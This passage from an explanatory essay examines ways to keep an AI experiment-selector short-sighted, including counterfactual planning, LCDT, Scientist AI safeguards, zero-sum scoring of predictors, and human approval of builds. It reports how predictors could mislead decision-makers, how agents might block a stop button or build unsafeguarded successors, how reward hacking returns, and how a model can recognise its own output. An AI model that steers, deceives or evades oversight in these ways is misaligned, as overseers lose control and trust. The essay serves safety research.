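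Even under this limit, a hidden cause can indicate which experiment to run next. In the two-disease example, the patient's group is a fact about the present, just as the disease is. To block this kind of foresight, the developer has to restrict the target to the disease and keep that restriction whenever the model learns a new hidden cause. The selector then has no reason to choose the context question first, and its diagnosis after two questions is right 75% of the time instead of always.

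### Withholding the selector's own record

A self-model needs examples of the selector's choices. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that an agent's ordinary log supplies them, because each entry pairs a situation with the action the agent took. A second learning system could use the log to predict the agent's behavior.

Deleting the choices from the log is not enough, because the results reveal them. Twelve direct-test results in a row show that nobody was building. But the selector needs those results to update its belief about the hypothesis. One solution is to keep only that belief, so that the world model starts afresh at every choice. Bengio and colleagues plan something similar for Scientist AI, which would keep no memory between questions. They would also avoid mentioning the AI in the questions, since a hidden agent might work out its situation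 from the wording.

A capable model may recognize its own output anyway. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, says that larger language models often detect that they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from the text they were trained on. One commenter reported seeing this too. Others doubted it and asked for a reproducible demonstration, but the discussion doesn't contain one.

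Even a selector with no self-model can forecast later discoveries, because it can learn from other laboratories' records that building things leads to them. Holtman's approach instead lets the agent learn about itself but keeps that knowledge out of the calculation that chooses its actions. A developer can check this if the self-model is a separate component, but not easily if one neural network makes all the predictions.

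### Why random later choices don't remove foresight

Another option is to replace the self-model with a fixed assumption about later choices. In the running example, assuming random choices preserves the foresight, even though that assumption looks neutral.

Suppose the selector scores each option by the predicted total number of steps, and assumes that a coin toss will decide every later choice between a direct test and the next step towards the exact result. The route to that result consists of two builds and the exact test. Each of these three steps takes two tosses on average, so a project run by coin toss takes six steps on average. Building first leaves two steps of the route, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5. Starting with a direct test leaves all three, for a total of 1 + 6 = 7, so the selector builds. After one build, the totals are 3 for building again and 5 for a direct test. Once the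 instrument is complete, they are 1 for the exact test and 3 for a direct test. The selector therefore follows the whole route.

These totals leave out the possibility that direct tests will reach 95% confidence first. The omission makes little difference, because that would take at least eight direct tests, and a random project runs that many only about one time in twenty.

Assuming that the selector's future choices are random removes information about what it will do, but not about what the instrument makes possible. This amounts to one round of policy iteration from a random policy. Starting from the short-sighted policy took more than one round because that policy never builds an instrument. A random policy sometimes finishes one from any starting point, so every build gets credit immediately. The gap between the options is also two steps, compared with one under an accurate self-model.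 With ten options at every choice, only one of which makes progress, the totals become 21 and 31.

Scoring each experiment as if no other will follow removes the foresight and makes the score strictly one-step again. If the selector has to answer right after the experiment, with payoffs of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a direct test is worth 0.2 and a build is worth nothing. Both require equal resources, so the selector tests. It would make the same choice if one build already existed, and the instrument's later uses could not change either value.

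A developer has to write the assumption that the project stops after one build into the calculation. If the developer instead used a learned model to predict how such projects turn out, the prediction would be based on abandoned projects, which may be rare and unusual.

### LCDT and its critics

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, another forum post, builds a general theory from a fixed assumption about later choices. An agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory picks the action with the best predicted effects. An agent that follows LCDT, or "lonely causal decision theory", does the same, but first cuts the last link in every causal path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then assigns each of those decisions a fixed prior, a set of probabilities that its present action cannot change.

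LCDT is mainly meant to prevent deception, since an agent gains nothing by misleading people whose decisions it believes it can't affect. In one of the post's test problems, an agent earns points for matching a person's choices over several rounds. It could earn more by deliberately failing the early rounds, because the person in the last round would then copy it. An LCDT agent instead matches the person each time.

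In the running example, however, LCDT can fail in the same way as random later choices. A build affects the instrument, which is not an agent, so LCDT doesn't cut that link. If the prior gives later builds and the exact test a reasonable chance, the first build still looks useful. The post acknowledges this problem, using the example of an agent that starts a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue the work.

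A commenter observed that a prior that the agent will do nothing afterwards would rule out such plans, while a prior that it will choose later actions by a similar method would restore them. The commenter worried that the do-nothing prior would severely impair the agent's reasoning, because gathering background knowledge and thinking a problem through also take several steps. In the comments, Holtman suggested a random prior as a safer choice, but the suggestion concerned a game against an opponent who learns from the agent's earlier moves. In the running example, a random prior would lead the agent to build.

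Critics also objected that LCDT requires contradictory beliefs. In one commenter's example, the agent burns somebody's kite but must believe this did not affect the person's later choices. It could therefore be 99% sure the kite is gone and 80% sure the person is still flying it. An experiment selector that used up the last blood sample could similarly expect to run further tests on it. Defenders replied that the contradiction exists only while the agent is choosing, because it learns from an accurate model in which its actions do affect others.

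A more practical objection is that an LCDT agent would accept any amount of harmful side effects that pass through other decisions in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its later self will act the same way whatever it does now. Defenders answered that it would do such things openly during training, when developers could correct it, but this helps only with situations that arise in training.

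LCDT also needs a world model that labels agents correctly. If the model represents a person as a mechanism made of cells, LCDT cuts no link and the protection disappears. When the labels are right, the agent sees no point in asking a person to open a door. It is also indifferent to a supervisor's approval if the supervisor decides after seeing the proposal, which makes LCDT hard to combine with human oversight. The post therefore recommends LCDT mainly for systems that imitate people, less for ones that carry out projects.

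### Planning in a deliberately inaccurate world

LCDT changes the agent's world model only when the agent chooses an action. Holtman calls this general approach counterfactual planning. The agent learns as accurate a model as it can, and a designer specifies how to alter it. The agent then finds the best action in the altered model and performs it in the real world.

One of Holtman's designs is an agent whose planning world ends after N steps, although the agent itself keeps acting. Holtman argues that this agent is easier to oversee because it will never develop capabilities that are useful only after more than N steps. In the running example, N would have to be below three. The argument also holds only if the reward contains no forecast. If the reward is a learned rating of how promising the laboratory's position is, the agent can choose to build even with N = 1, because the rating already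 accounts for what comes later.

Another design leaves the emergency stop button out of the planning world, so the agent gains nothing directly by protecting itself from the button. Similarly, a selector could use a planning world where its project always continues, which would remove its reason to avoid a review that might end the project. The selector would still be far-sighted, but this would remove one harmful use of its foresight.

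Holtman warns that indirect incentives remain. For example, an agent that plans to threaten people might block the button first because its threats would then work better. An agent might also build another agent without the safeguards, a problem Holtman describes as unsolved. A further safeguard shuts the agent down when its predicted score exceeds a limit. Developers could apply a similar limit to a selector's forecasts, so that the project would halt for inspection if the selector predicted unusually many discoveries from an option.

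### Training on data the selector did not influence

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses "consequence-blindness" to mean choosing outputs without regard to their effects on the future. Training on fixed records encourages this because it doesn't reward a model for influencing what happens later. A consequence-blind model may still predict later events when doing so improves its prediction of the next one.

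For an experiment selector, this would mean training the world model only on experiments that others chose, then freezing it. The selector could still use its own results to update its belief about the hypothesis, but its world model would no longer learn repeatedly from the selector's improved choices.

But other laboratories' records can teach the model that instruments lead to answers, or that a patient's group determines which test works. The model can also imitate the far-sighted people in those records. The condition becomes harder to meet as automated selectors spread, because more of the available records will come from systems with similar forecasts.

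### The safeguards in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues combine several of these measures. They would cut training off from real-world outcomes. They would also give each question one correct probability, so the system couldn't choose between answers based on their effects. Questions with impossible premises are an exception because any probability would fit, so the system should reject them. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

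Bengio and colleagues also consider whether the system could learn a theory of the world that contains hidden goals. They think this is unlikely because hidden goals would make the theory longer, and longer theories start with a lower probability. Ten extra bits would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the system considers the evidence. They say this threat needs more research.

Experiment design would exclude tampering with the sources of information and treat the AI's own computation as outside the hypothetical world. The system would also check proposed experiments for danger.

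These safeguards are meant to keep the system from pursuing goals, but they don't make its answers short-sighted. If a user asks for the remaining cost of each option in the running example, the correct answers are 3 and 4, and a selector that acts on them will choose to build. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for plans of action could bring back some of the risks.

Their own experiment score partly avoids the problem by measuring only what an experiment's result reveals about the theories. But theories are hidden causes, so an experiment can still score well for identifying a cause that shows where to look next.

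### Scoring rules that stop predictors from steering

If people decide which instruments to build after reading a forecast, the predictor may gain by misleading them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies how to remove that gain. Suppose a laboratory will build whichever of two instruments the predictor rates more likely to work. Instrument A has a 50% chance of working, and instrument B has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest predictor expects a penalty of 1 bit if the laboratory builds A and 0.81 bits if it builds B, because B's outcome is easier to predict. By reporting a 20% chance for A, the predictor gets the laboratory to build B and lowers its expected penalty.

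Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores always sum to zero, so predictors can't all gain from an easier question. The laboratory also relies on the most favorable forecast for each instrument. If one predictor gives A a 20% chance and the other gives it the true 50%, the laboratory buys A. The false forecast has an expected penalty of 1.32 bits and the true one 1 bit, so the first predictor's expected score is −0.32 and the second's is +0.32.

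Hudson proves that, if all the predictors know the true probabilities, the laboratory picks the best option whenever no predictor could do better by changing its own forecasts. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, and concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks that received credit for influencing the decision. Without competition, they became more accurate about the chosen action but, after an early improvement, much less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

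Hudson then retrained networks that had already learned to steer. Removing the credit for influence, which resembles training on historical data, reduced the steering. Making two slightly different predictions from the same network compete reduced it faster and further. This suggests that training on historical data alone may not be very effective once a model has learned to steer, although the evidence comes from one artificial environment.

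Zero-sum scoring doesn't make a selector short-sighted, since two honest predictors would both forecast a cost of 3 for building and 4 for testing. It is more useful when humans make the decisions, because it reduces the risk that a forecast is an attempt to influence them.

### Leaving foresight to an overseer

An overseer's judgment can replace the model's forecasts. The score would then be the information from the next result plus a bonus that the overseer sets for the experiment's expected later benefits. In the running example, the selector never starts the instrument without a bonus, but a bonus above 0.029 bits for each build makes it finish.

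In MONA's experiments, reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes, so the overseer has to set the bonus before seeing the result. The overseer also can't rely on the model's forecast, because the forecast would then still determine what the selector does. Even with these precautions, the overseer can make mistakes or overlook a useful instrument.

The table compares the measures. It assumes that the score's target is a hidden cause unless the measure changes the target.

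| Measure | Forecasts of later discoveries | Self-model | Hidden cause that shows where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula using only the next result | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Target restricted to the answer sought | Blocked only as a target | Not blocked | Blocked |
| No record of the selector's own choices | Not blocked | Partly blocked | Not blocked |
| Later choices assumed random | Not blocked | Replaced, but foresight remains | Not blocked |
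| No later experiment assumed | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| LCDT | Depends on the prior | Replaced by the prior | Not blocked |
| Planning world of one step | Blocked if the reward contains no forecast | Blocked on the same condition | Not blocked |
| Training only on others' data | Not blocked | Partly blocked | Not blocked |
| Zero-sum scoring of predictors | Not blocked, but honest | Not blocked | Not blocked |
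| Overseer as the only source of foresight | Model's forecasts blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |

### The price in lost discoveries

In the running example, the cap increases the number of steps needed to get an answer from 3 to 37, while in the voltage example it adds none. The average increase therefore depends on how often useful experiments require several builds first, which is likely to vary widely between fields.

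When a developer excludes forecasts from the score, the resulting loss can grow as the world model improves. The loss is zero if the model doesn't represent what the instrument can do, and 34 steps if it does.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes some informal experiments that fit this pattern. They compared four ordinary language models with four whose training gave earlier computation no credit for helping with later words. The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The restriction made little difference to the smallest model but hurt performance more as size increased. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence. The experiments also involved predicting text, where the restriction works differently from a cap on experiment selection.

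As the cap's disadvantages grow, developers face pressure to allow foresight again, especially if a competitor already has. They could do so without openly removing the cap, by adding a learned rating to separate close candidates, allowing packages of experiments, or keeping whichever version of the selector makes the most discoveries. Each change could look like routine tuning. In the running example, a learned bonus of 0.03 bits for promising equipment would be enough to reverse the first choice. A developer who wants to keep the cap would therefore need to repeat the paired tests for hidden lookahead after every such change.

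### Letting people build and the selector measure

As a middle course, developers can require human approval for every build and let the selector choose only among the measurements already available. The selector can use a strict score, or information about a hidden cause if the developers want it to choose context questions. People then provide the foresight about instruments, data and computing.

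In the running example, people who understand the instrument approve both builds and the selector runs the exact test, for a total of 3 steps. If each approval takes as much effort as *a* experiments, the total is 3 + 2*a*, which is below 37 when *a* is less than 17. Human review could therefore be quite slow and still avoid most of the extra effort caused by short-sightedness. It would also restore a protection that accurate forecasts removed in the medical-records example. Applying for access and copying the records with an old password would both need approval, and a person could refuse the copying.

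The arrangement works only if people can tell which tools are useful to build. With dozens of possible tools, they may ask the world model for advice, and its forecasts would again influence what gets built. This is less risky if the model has to list the experiments that a tool would make possible, because people can then check how the tool would lead to the predicted benefit as well as the benefit itself. Zero-sum scoring could reduce the model's incentive to slant its advice.

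The boundary between building and measuring is also unclear, since a calibration run may both reveal something about the hypothesis and make an instrument more precise. Counting every action with a lasting effect on later experiments as a build would remove the ambiguity, but more actions would need approval. Some measurements are harmful in themselves, such as reading confidential records that are already accessible, and would need separate rules.

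This is probably the best available compromise for a laboratory that buys a few expensive instruments a year, since people normally approve such purchases anyway. It is much harder to apply to an automated laboratory that writes its own software, because every new script can make further experiments possible. People would have to approve hundreds of small builds or authorize whole categories in advance, and within those categories the selector would again decide what to build.
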